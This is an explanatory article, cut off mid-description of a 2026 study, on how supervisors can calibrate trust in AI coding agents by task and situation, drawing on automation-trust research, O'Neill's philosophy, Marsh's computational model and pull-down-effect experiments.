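# Trusting automated agents by situation, and stating when a supervisor relies on them

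## General trust and situation-specific trust: what the terms mean

General trust in an automated agent is a single level of trust that a person applies to everything the agent does. Situation-specific trust varies with the task, the function in use and the conditions at the time. Researchers have studied how people come to trust machines since the 1980s, at first mostly with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, and later with driver assistance in cars. The same question now applies to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out work in many steps, such as writing software or handling e-mail. An agent's supervisor is the person who sets its task, watches its work and can step in.

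A supervisor on a software team might have a coding agent that is good at routine edits, such as renaming a function or updating documentation, but poor at database migrations. A migration changes how a database organises its data, or moves the data to a different database product. The supervisor doesn't have time to read everything the agent produces. If they tell a colleague "I trust the agent", the colleague still doesn't know whether anyone checks the migrations.

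This agent is invented, but real agents also do better on some tasks than others. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) sorted agents' pull requests by type of task. A pull request is a proposed change to a code base, which its maintainers merge or reject. Maintainers accepted 84.0% of chores and 82.1% of documentation changes, but only 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. Some of that gap may come from laxer review of documentation. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 pull requests from five coding agents and found a similar pattern. Maintainers merged narrow, well-defined work more often and more consistently than work that needed a broad understanding of the project, though the difference shrank in the last quarter of the period studied.

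Figures for database work are lower. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) describes an automated attempt to move 1,006 files of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, another database product. The system generated new scripts for 623 of the files, and 380 of those scripts ran. That is 37.8% of the original files, and a script that runs may still do the wrong thing.

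### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely adopted definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people's trust in each other and in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The vulnerability matters as much as the uncertainty. A bad edit to a source file usually leaves the old version in the project's history, but a bad database command may leave nothing to restore. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested live agents on nine database engines, using planted marker rows to detect losses. In one arm, 392 trials permanently lost rows. In 215 of these, the agent destroyed only rows in a backup table and the originals survived. In the other 177, the damage went beyond the backup.

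Trustworthiness is a property of the agent and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, trace the separation of trust from trustworthiness to a 1995 model of trust between people by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who divided trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Integrity and benevolence don't suit machines well, so Lee and See replaced the three with performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). In their graph of trust against trustworthiness, they simplify further and treat trustworthiness as capability.

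A supervisor can only estimate a system's capability. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) therefore separates a system's trustworthiness from people's perception of it. That perception can be wrong for reasons as ordinary as an incomplete check. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), a test in which coding agents moved whole software projects to a new language or set of tools, 252 runs completed the move but broke the program's behaviour. A supervisor who checked only that the move was complete would have judged all 252 favourably.

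Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent's output or action stand, without checking it or doing the task oneself. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the agent ("it got the last forty edits right") shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of setting up the automation and confidence in one's own skill also help shape the intention. A shortage of time can still prevent people from using automation that they trust and intend to use.

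Self-confidence strongly affects how much people trust and rely on automation. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. By the same logic, a supervisor who has written migrations for ten years will take one over from an agent sooner than a newcomer who trusts the agent equally.

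According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), operators under a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it. For example, a supervisor with thirty changes waiting at the end of the day may approve a migration they have doubts about. So a log of approvals records when supervisors relied on the agent, but it is only indirect evidence that they trusted it.

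### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by how well it matches what the automation can do, and they distinguish several ways in which the match can fail. Numbers make these easier to tell apart. Suppose the coding agent gets 95% of routine edits right and 45% of migrations, and that 90 of every 100 tasks are edits. Its overall success rate is then 90%. Suppose also that the supervisor's trust can be read off from the success rate they expect. (Trust is an attitude and not a forecast, so this is a stand-in.)

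Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. If a supervisor expects the agent to succeed 90% of the time on every kind of task, that expectation is perfectly calibrated over all tasks together, but it is 45 points too high for migrations and 5 points too low for edits. Testing the supervisor's calibration on the pooled tasks would not reveal these errors, which is the main reason calibration alone is not enough.

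Resolution is how precisely trust differentiates levels of capability. It is poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. A supervisor who expects success rates of 92% on edits and 87% on migrations has noticed that migrations go worse, but expects a 5-point difference when the actual difference is 50 points. Good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration. A supervisor who expects 65% on edits and 15% on migrations has the difference right but is 30 points too pessimistic about both.

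Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes rather than the system as a whole. It is easy to confuse with resolution, because a supervisor with one level of trust for all of an agent's functions cannot have any resolution between those functions. But the same supervisor might still have good resolution between agents, comparing three rivals very accurately and trusting the strongest most. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (Borg, 2024) applies both ideas to AI tools that restructure code. Resolution is poor if developers trust assistants of differing ability equally. Specificity matters because one assistant may repair some kinds of badly structured code well and others badly, and Borg suggests that developers may need help to learn which.

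Deciding how finely to divide the functions is harder than it looks. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, agents scored 31.4 on replacing the tools that build a program and 5.6 on rewriting a program in another language. A supervisor could reasonably class both tasks as "migration", but would then place the same level of trust in two quite different capabilities.

Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the surroundings. In the Oracle-to-PostgreSQL move, functions, procedures and indexes were the parts that failed most often, because the tables and other structures they depended on did not match what the generated code assumed. Such code can fail because the new database is only partly built when the tool writes it. The tool may do better with the same kind of file later in the project, and a supervisor with high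 temporal specificity would trust it less at the start.

Lee and See compare low temporal specificity to a time delay. They draw on experiments in which Lee and Moray modelled operators' trust with a first-order differential equation. In the model, trust changes most immediately after a fault, then by smaller and smaller amounts. The model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in the operators' overall patterns of reliance. Suppose an update to the coding agent cuts its success rate on a task from 90% to 45%, and the supervisor's trust closes a fifth of the remaining gap each day. The supervisor expects 81% after one day and still expects about 60% after five. In the meantime, they have let through work they would have checked had they known about the drop.

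General trust, in these terms, has low functional and temporal specificity, while situation-specific trust is high in both. The philosophical paper *Contextual Trust* (2023) expresses situation-specific trust as A trusts B to do X in context C, where A may not trust B to do X in some other context. In one of its examples, a car owner trusts a friend to drive the car in the suburbs but not in the city. General trust can be written as A trusts B, with no task or context specified.

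### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways in which reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

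With the coding agent, misuse is letting a migration through unread, and disuse is redoing every routine edit by hand. A supervisor with only general trust will find it hard to avoid both, because if they trust the agent enough to leave the edits alone, they will leave the migrations alone too, and if they trust it so little that they check the migrations, they will also check the edits. Which failure is worse depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm an undetected error does.

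Misuse and disuse are things people do, and they usually go together with overtrust and distrust, which are things people think. But an overloaded supervisor who approves a migration despite misgivings is misusing the agent without overtrusting it. Teaching that supervisor more about the agent's weaknesses would not help much, since they already know them, but a shorter approval queue might.

### Three layers of trust, and a confusing name

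Later research often starts from Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which divides trust by its source. McGrath and colleagues summarise its three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's fairly stable tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting, and it varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the setting, including task difficulty, workload and risk, and on the person's passing states, such as self-confidence, mood and spare attention. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of the system. Initial learned trust forms before first use, from the system's reputation or a manual, and dynamic learned trust changes during use.

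"Situational trust" differs from situation-specific trust. Hoff and Bashir's term covers trust as circumstances affect it, and many of those circumstances have no bearing on what the agent can do. Pearson et al. (2016) asked 126 people to choose routes for a convoy with advice from an automated aid and from a human source, and found that trust in the aid fell as workload rose. This is a change in situational trust, but a person learns nothing about the aid's quality from being busy. Similarly, a supervisor who trusts the coding agent less on a bad morning shows varying situational trust, but may not know that the agent is weak at migrations. A study can therefore report that trust "depends on the situation" without providing evidence of situation-specific trust, which would require showing that trust depends on the agent's capability in that situation.

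*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) objects that the model does not clearly separate situational from learned trust, and that researchers have confused the literature by using the terms interchangeably. Its account of experience is more useful to a supervisor. Drivers who have met only a few kinds of road situation remain inexperienced however far they have driven, so experience should be counted in distinct situations rather than in hours or kilometres. Trust can therefore be well calibrated for some situations and poorly calibrated for others, especially those a person meets for the first time. By this measure, a supervisor who has watched the coding agent make five hundred good edits has almost no experience of it with databases, but still has a great deal of learned trust in it when approving its first migration.

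### Trust boundaries

A supervisor's trust boundary is the line between when they rely on the agent and when they check its work, approve its actions beforehand or take over. (In computer security, the phrase means a line between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. One of Tufts University's examples is the line between the public internet and a private network.) For the coding agent, a supervisor might write: "I merge routine edits unread if the tests pass. I read every migration and run it on a copy of the database first. When the tests are broken, I read everything."

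The first two sentences limit the supervisor's reliance by function, and the third changes that limit when conditions change. All three state what the supervisor does, so they are statements about reliance. A colleague can check them against what the supervisor did last week, which isn't possible with "I trust the agent". They also allow for reasons other than doubt about the agent's ability. A supervisor may believe that the agent will delete the right table ninety-nine times in a hundred and still have a person review each deletion first, because a table deleted by mistake may have no backup.

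## Theory: the case for trusting by situation and the case for general trust

Coding agents do some tasks much better than others, but that alone doesn't mean a supervisor should keep a separate level of trust for each. Separate judgements take time and evidence to form, whereas a supervisor can apply a single view of the agent to any task straight away. Philosophers have debated this choice mostly as it applies to trust between people. At least one computer scientist has tried to express it numerically, and a simple calculation of the harm errors cause is mostly enough to show when the choice matters.

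### O'Neill on polls and particular judgements

Around 2000, British opinion polls seemed to show that the public was losing trust in politicians, doctors, the police and most other office-holders, and commentators called this a crisis of trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) doubted that the polls captured what people thought. She argued that most people would want to answer that they trust some professionals and not others, and in some matters and not others. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach her child arithmetic but not citizenship, her family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack, and her bank with her current account but not her life savings. Pollsters don't ask for answers like these, so people average their judgements and report the average.

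In a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill cites a 2007 poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. A respondent who trusts doctors in general may still mistrust the one who treated a relative badly. O'Neill calls the answer to the pollster an attitude, and the view of the particular doctor a judgement. (Her use of "attitude" is narrower than Lee and See's, which covers all trust.) Attitudes in her sense are uniform and people can hold them without any evidence, while judgements distinguish between cases and evidence can show them to be wrong.

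Her case for judgements starts from the claim that trust benefits the person who gives it only if the other party deserves it. Investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff lost money, and some parents risked measles because they wrongly mistrusted the vaccine. To place trust well, a person needs evidence of the other party's honesty, competence and reliability, and that evidence usually concerns a particular matter. *O'Neill 1*, the University of Cambridge's summary of her research, quotes her as saying that people must first judge trustworthiness "in specific matters".

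Other people's trust is a poor substitute for such evidence. O'Neill cites an advertisement claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, and replies that they can. A supervisor who trusts a coding agent because thousands of teams use it makes the same mistake, since those teams may use it only for routine edits.

Performance statistics can have the same flaw as the polls. O'Neill criticises school league tables for counting exam passes as if a pass in any subject were worth the same. An overall success rate for a coding agent adds up edits and migrations in the same way.

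O'Neill also compares what people tell pollsters with what they do. People who seriously mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, and most people do neither. So when people have alternatives, their choices are better evidence of trust than their answers. When they have no alternatives, she thinks their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. An overloaded supervisor's approvals are similarly poor evidence of either.

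The argument is persuasive, but it only shows that uniform trust goes wrong when trustworthiness varies from matter to matter. It doesn't show that the variation is always large enough to change what anyone should do, or that people can discover it easily. O'Neill says that trustworthiness is much harder to establish than trust, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. She also accepts that checking must stop somewhere, since somebody has to trust the auditors who check a company's accounts.

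### "A trusts B" and "A trusts B to do X"

Philosophers call "A trusts B to do X" three-place trust, because it connects two people and a task, and they call "A trusts B" two-place trust. They disagree about which kind is basic, meaning which one explains the other. If three-place trust is basic, "I trust Anna" is shorthand for the things I trust Anna to do. If two-place trust is basic, I trust Anna to feed the cat because I trust Anna.

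O'Neill's examples all have three places, and most philosophers have treated that form as fundamental. *Trust within Limits* reports that Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton disagree, holding that trust is fundamentally two-place, like love and friendship. People don't love a friend *to do* something. They do things for their friends and expect things of them because they are friends, and it would be odd to explain the friendship as a list of those expectations.

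There are good arguments for the view that trust is a two-place attitude (A trusts B). Suppose Anna has a key to my flat, knows a secret of mine and is looking after my cat. My trust in her explains why I rely on her in these three ways and why I also turn to her when a pipe bursts, which neither of us had ever thought about. Three separate judgements about the key, the secret and the cat would not explain why I turn to her about the pipe. Distrust seems to fit the two-place pattern even better. "I distrust him" is ordinary English, but "I distrust him to feed the cat" is not, and if distrust is an attitude to a person, then trust may well be one too.

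Other philosophers have raised similar objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Karen Jones argued in 2004 that three-place accounts leave out a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. Someone who no longer feels safe on a train after a bombing may not have changed their mind about what any particular passenger will do. Paul Faulkner goes further than Domenicucci and Holton by taking the one-place form, "X is trusting", as basic.

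*Trust within Limits* defends the view that the basic form of trust is "X trusts Y in domain D", a position between the two-place and three-place views. It argues that trust has to be specific to a domain if we are to make sense of how it relates to distrust, trustworthiness and belief in someone's goodwill. A domain is wider than a single task. If I trust Anna in money matters, that covers lending her money and letting her pay a bill for me, including bills I haven't thought of yet, but it doesn't cover surgery. This form is probably the most useful one for a supervisor, because "routine edits" is a domain and nobody could write down a separate judgement for every edit.

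The two-place view may apply only in part to machines. Its best examples depend on a relationship in which each person cares about the other, but a supervisor can decide whether to read a coding agent's work without supposing that the agent cares about them. The view is also about which kind of trust explains the other, so it leaves open how far trust should extend. I can trust Anna in the two-place sense, and think this kind of trust is the more basic one, without letting her fly a plane. The point of the burst pipe example does apply to machines. Unlike a list of tasks, a general view of someone guides us in situations we never considered.

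### Marsh's model of trust

One early attempt to put these kinds of trust into a single calculation came from computer science. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, wanted artificial agents to be able to decide whether to cooperate with each other. The model uses three quantities, each of which runs from −1 up to, but not including, +1:

- **Basic trust**, written Tₓ, is agent x's disposition to trust, built up from all its experience.
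- **General trust**, written Tₓ(y), is x's trust in another agent y, whatever the situation.
- **Situational trust**, written Tₓ(y, α), is x's trust in y in a situation α.

Marsh's basic, general and situational trust correspond to the one-place, two-place and three-place forms. His situational trust always concerns a particular agent in a particular situation, so it differs from Hoff and Bashir's concept of the same name. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. He gives trust a numerical value, where −1 means complete distrust and 0 means no trust, perhaps because one agent has never met the other. He rules out +1 because complete trust would be blind, and he doesn't count blind trust as trust.

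The formula for situational trust is:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

Utility is what x stands to gain, on a scale from −1 to +1. Importance is how much the situation matters to x at the time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate of general trust comes from x's past trust in y. Marsh's "realist" averages the past values, the "optimist" takes the highest and the "pessimist" takes the lowest.

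Agent x then compares the result with a cooperation threshold:

cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + estimated general trust) × importance

If situational trust is above the threshold, x cooperates.

In Marsh's worked example, two furniture movers each have a piece too heavy to carry alone, and one is deciding whether to accept the other's help. He puts the utility at 0.8, the importance at 0.5 and his past trust in his colleague at 0.63, so his situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.252. He puts the risk at 0.4 and his colleague's competence at 0.7, which gives a threshold of 0.4 ÷ (0.7 + 0.63) × 0.5, or about 0.150. He accepts the help because his situational trust is above the threshold.

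In a variation, the first mover trusts the other much less, at 0.25, and the job is more important, at 0.85. Utility is still 0.8, while risk is 0.3 and competence is 0.8. His situational trust is now 0.17, below the threshold of 0.243, so he would prefer not to cooperate, but he has strict orders to move the furniture. Marsh suggests several "safety nets" for this case, such as moving each piece a little at a time or watching the other mover's progress continuously. Similarly, a supervisor who doesn't trust an agent enough to hand it a migration can let it work in small steps or review each step.

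### Does the multiplication make sense?

Multiplying by importance turns out to have no effect on the decision. Importance appears on both sides of the comparison, so as long as it is above zero it cancels out, and x cooperates when:

utility × general trust > risk ÷ (competence + general trust)

For the first job this is 0.504 against 0.301, and for the second it is 0.2 against 0.286. The answers are the same as before, and would be at any level of importance. Yet Marsh generally holds that an important job needs more trust, because it is too important to do badly. Removing importance from situational trust but keeping it in the threshold would produce that effect. The second mover would then refuse help at an importance of 0.85 (0.2 against 0.243) and accept it at 0.5 (0.2 against 0.143).

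Marsh also considers the opposite attitude to importance, in which a job is so urgent that somebody has to do it. For that case he offers a second threshold formula, which divides by importance instead of multiplying by it, so importance doesn't cancel and a more urgent job is easier to hand over. Whether importance should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on why the job is important.

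Multiplying by utility is easier to defend, though not as a measure of trust. Marsh reads trust values as subjective probabilities that the other agent will behave in a trustworthy way. If the benefit of a migration doubles, the formula doubles the supervisor's situational trust, even though the agent is no more likely to get the migration right. But multiplying the chance of success by the gain from success is a standard way to work out what an action is worth, so the product makes more sense as a measure of how strong the case for relying on the agent is, with trust as one part of it.

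Negative numbers cause worse problems. If a situation has a utility of −1 and x's trust in y is −1, the product is +1, so complete distrust in a terrible situation becomes the greatest possible trust. Marsh labels this behaviour Machiavellian in his table of results. Negative trust can also distort the threshold. If general trust is −0.8 and competence is 0.3, the formula divides by −0.5, and a perceived risk of 1 gives a threshold of −2 at full importance. In the riskiest kind of situation, agent x would then cooperate with somebody it strongly distrusts. Marsh calls such results nonsensical, attributes them to the trust term in the threshold, and suggests removing it. In a later chapter, *And so, to Calculations*, he restates the model without the term, keeps the threshold between 0 and 1, and uses only positive values for utility and importance.

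Utility, importance and risk describe the situation, so the agent's ability at the task has to enter the calculation through perceived competence and through the experience behind the general trust estimate. Marsh prefers to average only over similar situations, and this choice matters a lot to a supervisor. Suppose a supervisor pools all their experience of a coding agent that is good at edits and bad at migrations. An optimist would trust it with migrations as if they were edits, which is likely to lead to misuse. A pessimist would trust it with edits as if they were migrations, which is likely to lead to disuse. A realist would use the average, which is too low for edits and too high for migrations.

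Marsh has a separate rule for when agent x knows agent y but has never seen y in this kind of situation. Agent x multiplies y's average competence in other situations by general trust. If a supervisor has only seen an agent perform edits, with a competence of 0.98, and has a general trust of 0.9, the supervisor estimates the agent's competence at its first database migration as 0.88, without any evidence from database work.

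### What treating all tasks alike costs

Marsh's numbers are hard to relate to anything a supervisor could measure. A simpler calculation needs only success rates and costs. Suppose that, of every 100 tasks, a coding agent gets 90 routine edits that it does correctly 98% of the time, and 10 migrations that it does correctly 60% of the time. Its average is 94.2%. Suppose also that checking a task costs 1 unit of effort and finds any error, and that an error nobody catches costs 10. (To keep things simple, fixing an error found by a check costs nothing more.)

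Missing an error is 10 times as bad as having to check a task, so a supervisor should check a task when its chance of error is above 10%. That chance is 2% for routine edits and 40% for migrations, so the supervisor should check the migrations but not the routine edits.

| What the supervisor checks | Checks | Errors missed, on average | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.8 | 58 |
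| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All migrations, no edits | 10 | 1.8 | 28 |
| Half the migrations, no edits | 5 | 3.8 | 43 |

A supervisor whose trust matches the agent's average reliability expects an error in 5.8% of tasks. This is below the 10% threshold for checking, so they check nothing, at a total cost of 58, more than twice what is necessary. Four in every ten migrations are faulty, and all of those get through. Being more cautious about every task would be worse, because checking everything costs 100.

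The last row is for a supervisor who recognises only half the migrations, perhaps because some are hidden in larger changes. That supervisor still gets half the benefit of perfect sorting, so separating tasks is worthwhile even if the supervisor does it badly.

These results depend on the cost of an error. The supervisor should check nothing, not even migrations, if a missed error costs less than 2.5, and everything, including routine edits, if it costs more than 50. The supervisor gains from treating the tasks differently only when the cost is between those two figures. Similarly, a difference in ability matters only if it puts the tasks on opposite sides of the 10% line. If the agent got 92% of migrations right, it would still be worse at migrations than at edits, but its 8% error rate would be below the line, so the supervisor should check neither.

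So O'Neill's argument for situation-specific trust holds only when the right decision differs between situations, and a difference in trustworthiness alone isn't enough to guarantee that. The right decision can also differ when the agent is equally able in both situations but a mistake would do more harm in one. Table deletions, for example, are worth reviewing even though the agent almost always gets them right.

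### The case for general trust

The calculation assumes that the supervisor can tell edits from migrations without effort. If they can't, general trust has an advantage because it saves attention. Perfect sorting reduces the total from 58 units to 28 over 100 tasks, a saving of 0.3 units per task. If identifying the kind of task takes more than that, or about a third of a full check, the supervisor would do better not to sort the tasks. If they would recognise only half the migrations, the limit is 0.15 units.

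Distinctions between situations are useful only if a supervisor can see them before starting to check. Migrations are usually easy to identify, since many projects keep them in their own folder. Other distinctions are much harder to draw. An agent might be good at edits in general but bad at those that depend on the timing of two processes, and a supervisor may not be able to tell which edits those are without reading the code closely, which is most of the work of checking it.

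Trust between people also saves attention. Marsh cites work by Shapiro and colleagues on business relationships, in which trust reduces the need for monitoring and lets people decide faster. A manager who had to judge each employee afresh for each task would get little benefit from having employees. People may also find separate judgements hard to maintain, though this needs to be tested in experiments.

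General trust is also useful in situations nobody planned for. Suppose the supervisor has decided how to treat edits and migrations, but not certificates, and the agent proposes to replace an expired security certificate. Marsh describes trust as a generalisation that lets an agent act when it lacks information. He says such decisions will often be worse than well-informed ones, but can be better than making no decision at all. In his later chapter, the trusting agent, x, treats a stranger according to its basic trust unless it has better information, such as a reputation or a referral.

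This is a good argument for having some kind of default, but general trust is only one way to choose it. A supervisor could also decide to check anything that their existing rules don't cover. They would then know what to do about the certificate without having to guess an agent's skill with certificates from its skill with edits. If new kinds of task are rare, the extra checks take little time. If most tasks are new in some way, the supervisor ends up checking nearly everything, and a general view of the agent becomes much more attractive.

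General trust makes most sense when errors do little harm, when the agent's abilities are fairly even, or when new kinds of task keep arriving. An assistant that suggests titles for internal documents might meet all three conditions. A coding agent with access to a live database meets at most one, so its supervisor has good reason to judge the tasks with the most dangerous errors separately. The supervisor can still rely on a general view of the agent for the rest.

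### Continued testing

So far, we have assumed that the supervisor knows the agent gets 98% of edits and 60% of migrations right. Real supervisors have to estimate these rates, which can change with the next update. Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how people work with machines, argue that trusting is a continuing activity. They say people should keep testing what an automated agent can do and where it fails, instead of settling on a level of trust.

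This adds to situation-specific trust, because sensible checks can leave a supervisor badly informed. Someone who checks only migrations gets regular evidence about them, but learns about errors in edits only when they cause trouble later. Suppose an update reduces the agent's success rate on routine edits from 98% to 85%. Missed errors in edits rise from an average of 1.8 to 13.5 per 100 tasks, at an extra cost of 117. Checking every edit would now be worthwhile, but the supervisor has no reason to start.

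Spot checks could help the supervisor notice if an update has made the agent's edits less reliable. Checking one edit in ten adds 9 checks per 100 tasks, but catching errors saves the equivalent of 1.8 checks on average, so the net extra work is equivalent to 7.2 checks. Over 300 tasks, the supervisor would make 27 spot checks. They would expect to find about half an error at the old error rate, so usually none or one, and about four at the new rate. A single error in 27 checks wouldn't mean much, but four would be a good reason to start reading edits again.

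Testing can also justify fewer checks. If the supervisor checks 50 migrations after an update and finds two errors, the observed error rate is 4%, well below the 10% at which checking stops being worthwhile. If a bad migration can destroy data, the supervisor might still want to wait before reducing checks, because an agent with a true error rate of 10% would do at least this well about one time in nine.

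Continual testing can damage relationships between people, and the calculation leaves out that harm. Some philosophers hold that a person who looks for evidence about a friend has already stopped trusting them, and a friend who found out might agree. This worry matters little for a coding agent, because there is no friendship to damage. The practical limit is the harm that the test itself can do. A supervisor can test how an agent handles an unfamiliar migration on a copy of the database, where the worst outcome is having to make another copy.

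## Experiments and surveys: does people's trust distinguish one situation from another?

Judging each kind of task separately helps a supervisor only if they can keep one judgement from affecting another. To test whether people can do this, psychologists have given them several automated aids, or one AI system with several jobs, and made some parts more reliable than others. Researchers call trust component-specific if a person's trust in each part depends only on how that part performs, and system-wide if a failure in one part also lowers trust in the others. They call the undeserved loss of trust in the reliable parts the pull-down effect.

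### One faulty aid among several

The earliest experiments suggested that people judge each part of an automated system separately. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to act, while the other two worked perfectly. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others.

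In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 participants monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system, and didn't seem to judge each aid on its own record.

Later papers usually cite the journal version, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), as Keller and Rice (2010). Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, say that the earlier study's aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and they point out two weaknesses. The sample was small and came from a single university. The system also had only two gauges, so a faulty aid made up half of it, and trusting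 the whole system less was not much of a mistake.

Follow-up experiments therefore made the bad aid a smaller share of the aids. Rice and Geels used four gauges, with three perfect aids for each imperfect one, and the pull-down effect remained. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark still found it with eight gauges and one aid that was only 70% reliable. The effect was stronger when the bad aid gave false alarms than when it missed faults.

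*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) used four simulated drones instead of gauges, a task closer to supervising AI agents. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) gives the details. The drones flew to targets by themselves, and an automatic system labelled the vehicle at each target as enemy or friendly. The 161 students could accept the label without checking it or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Some students in each group were told the drones' accuracy in advance and received feedback after each response.

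Without that information, students who had a bad drone trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Students with the information rated the bad drone lower than the others, so it helped them tell the drones apart. But Walliser and colleagues report that a bad drone still made these students less accurate and more inclined to check, and that they still trusted the three perfect drones less. Shaw found that information improved trust ratings much more than performance.

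Rice and colleagues looked for the same effect in two online surveys. In the first, 94 people imagined being on a flight, and some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Everyone then rated their trust in the mask system, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video from −3 to +3. In the second, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and some of them read that its low-fuel light was faulty. Trust was lower after a failure in both surveys, and the size of the drop varied between devices. But the statistical tests cover all five devices together, so they don't show how much trust the working devices lost. The only personal characteristic that predicted the loss of trust was how negatively people feel when automation fails, which accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. Age, gender, income and education didn't predict it.

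Some of this lost trust may be sensible. A passenger who knows nothing else about the flaps could reasonably trust them less after seeing the masks drop by mistake, because the same airline maintains both. The informed students in the drone experiment did not have this reason, because they knew that the other three drones were perfect.

Making the parts seem more distinct can reduce the pull-down effect, though not every attempt has worked. Kluck and colleagues gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, but people still judged them as a group. Lopez and colleagues tried voices instead, in an experiment where 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, by hand or through an automated assistant. The automation worked perfectly in the first half of the experiment, but its reliability in one room dropped to 60% in the second. Students' trust changed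 for every room when a single assistant spoke for the whole house, but fell only for the faulty room when each room had an assistant with its own name and voice.

In both versions, students reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty room. Those who heard one voice therefore distinguished less clearly between the rooms in their trust, but still relied on each room's automation according to its record. A coding agent that handles edits and migrations under one name is more like the house with one voice, so what a supervisor says about trusting it may be a poor guide to what they check.

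Experienced operators may be better than students at distinguishing reliable agents from unreliable ones. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. The pilots watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone, but it didn't significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference either. A study of 13 people can easily miss a modest effect, and Lyons says the result needs replication.

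### One AI system with several tasks

The parts of an AI agent are harder to see than gauges or drones. A supervisor who has only seen an agent edit code must guess how it will handle a database, and people seem to be bad at such guesses. In *Do large language models perform the way people expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan asked people to predict an agent's performance on one task from its performance on another. According to the summary in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted well when the agent was a human and poorly when it was a language model.

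Work by Dreyfuss and Raux from the same year suggests that this is partly because people assume language models find the same things difficult as humans do. Someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add up a bill, but a language model that solves the problem may still get the bill wrong. The experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* tested predictions of choices rather than factual answers, and people again predicted other humans' choices much more accurately than AI's. The models in these studies are now old, but newer ones won't necessarily be easier to predict, because the errors come partly from how people generalise.

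*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far people's expectations of an AI assistant carry over from one task to the next. In the study, 240 US adults did three tasks with the same assistant: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. The AI's answers came from a script that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The order of tasks varied so that each came first, second and third equally often.

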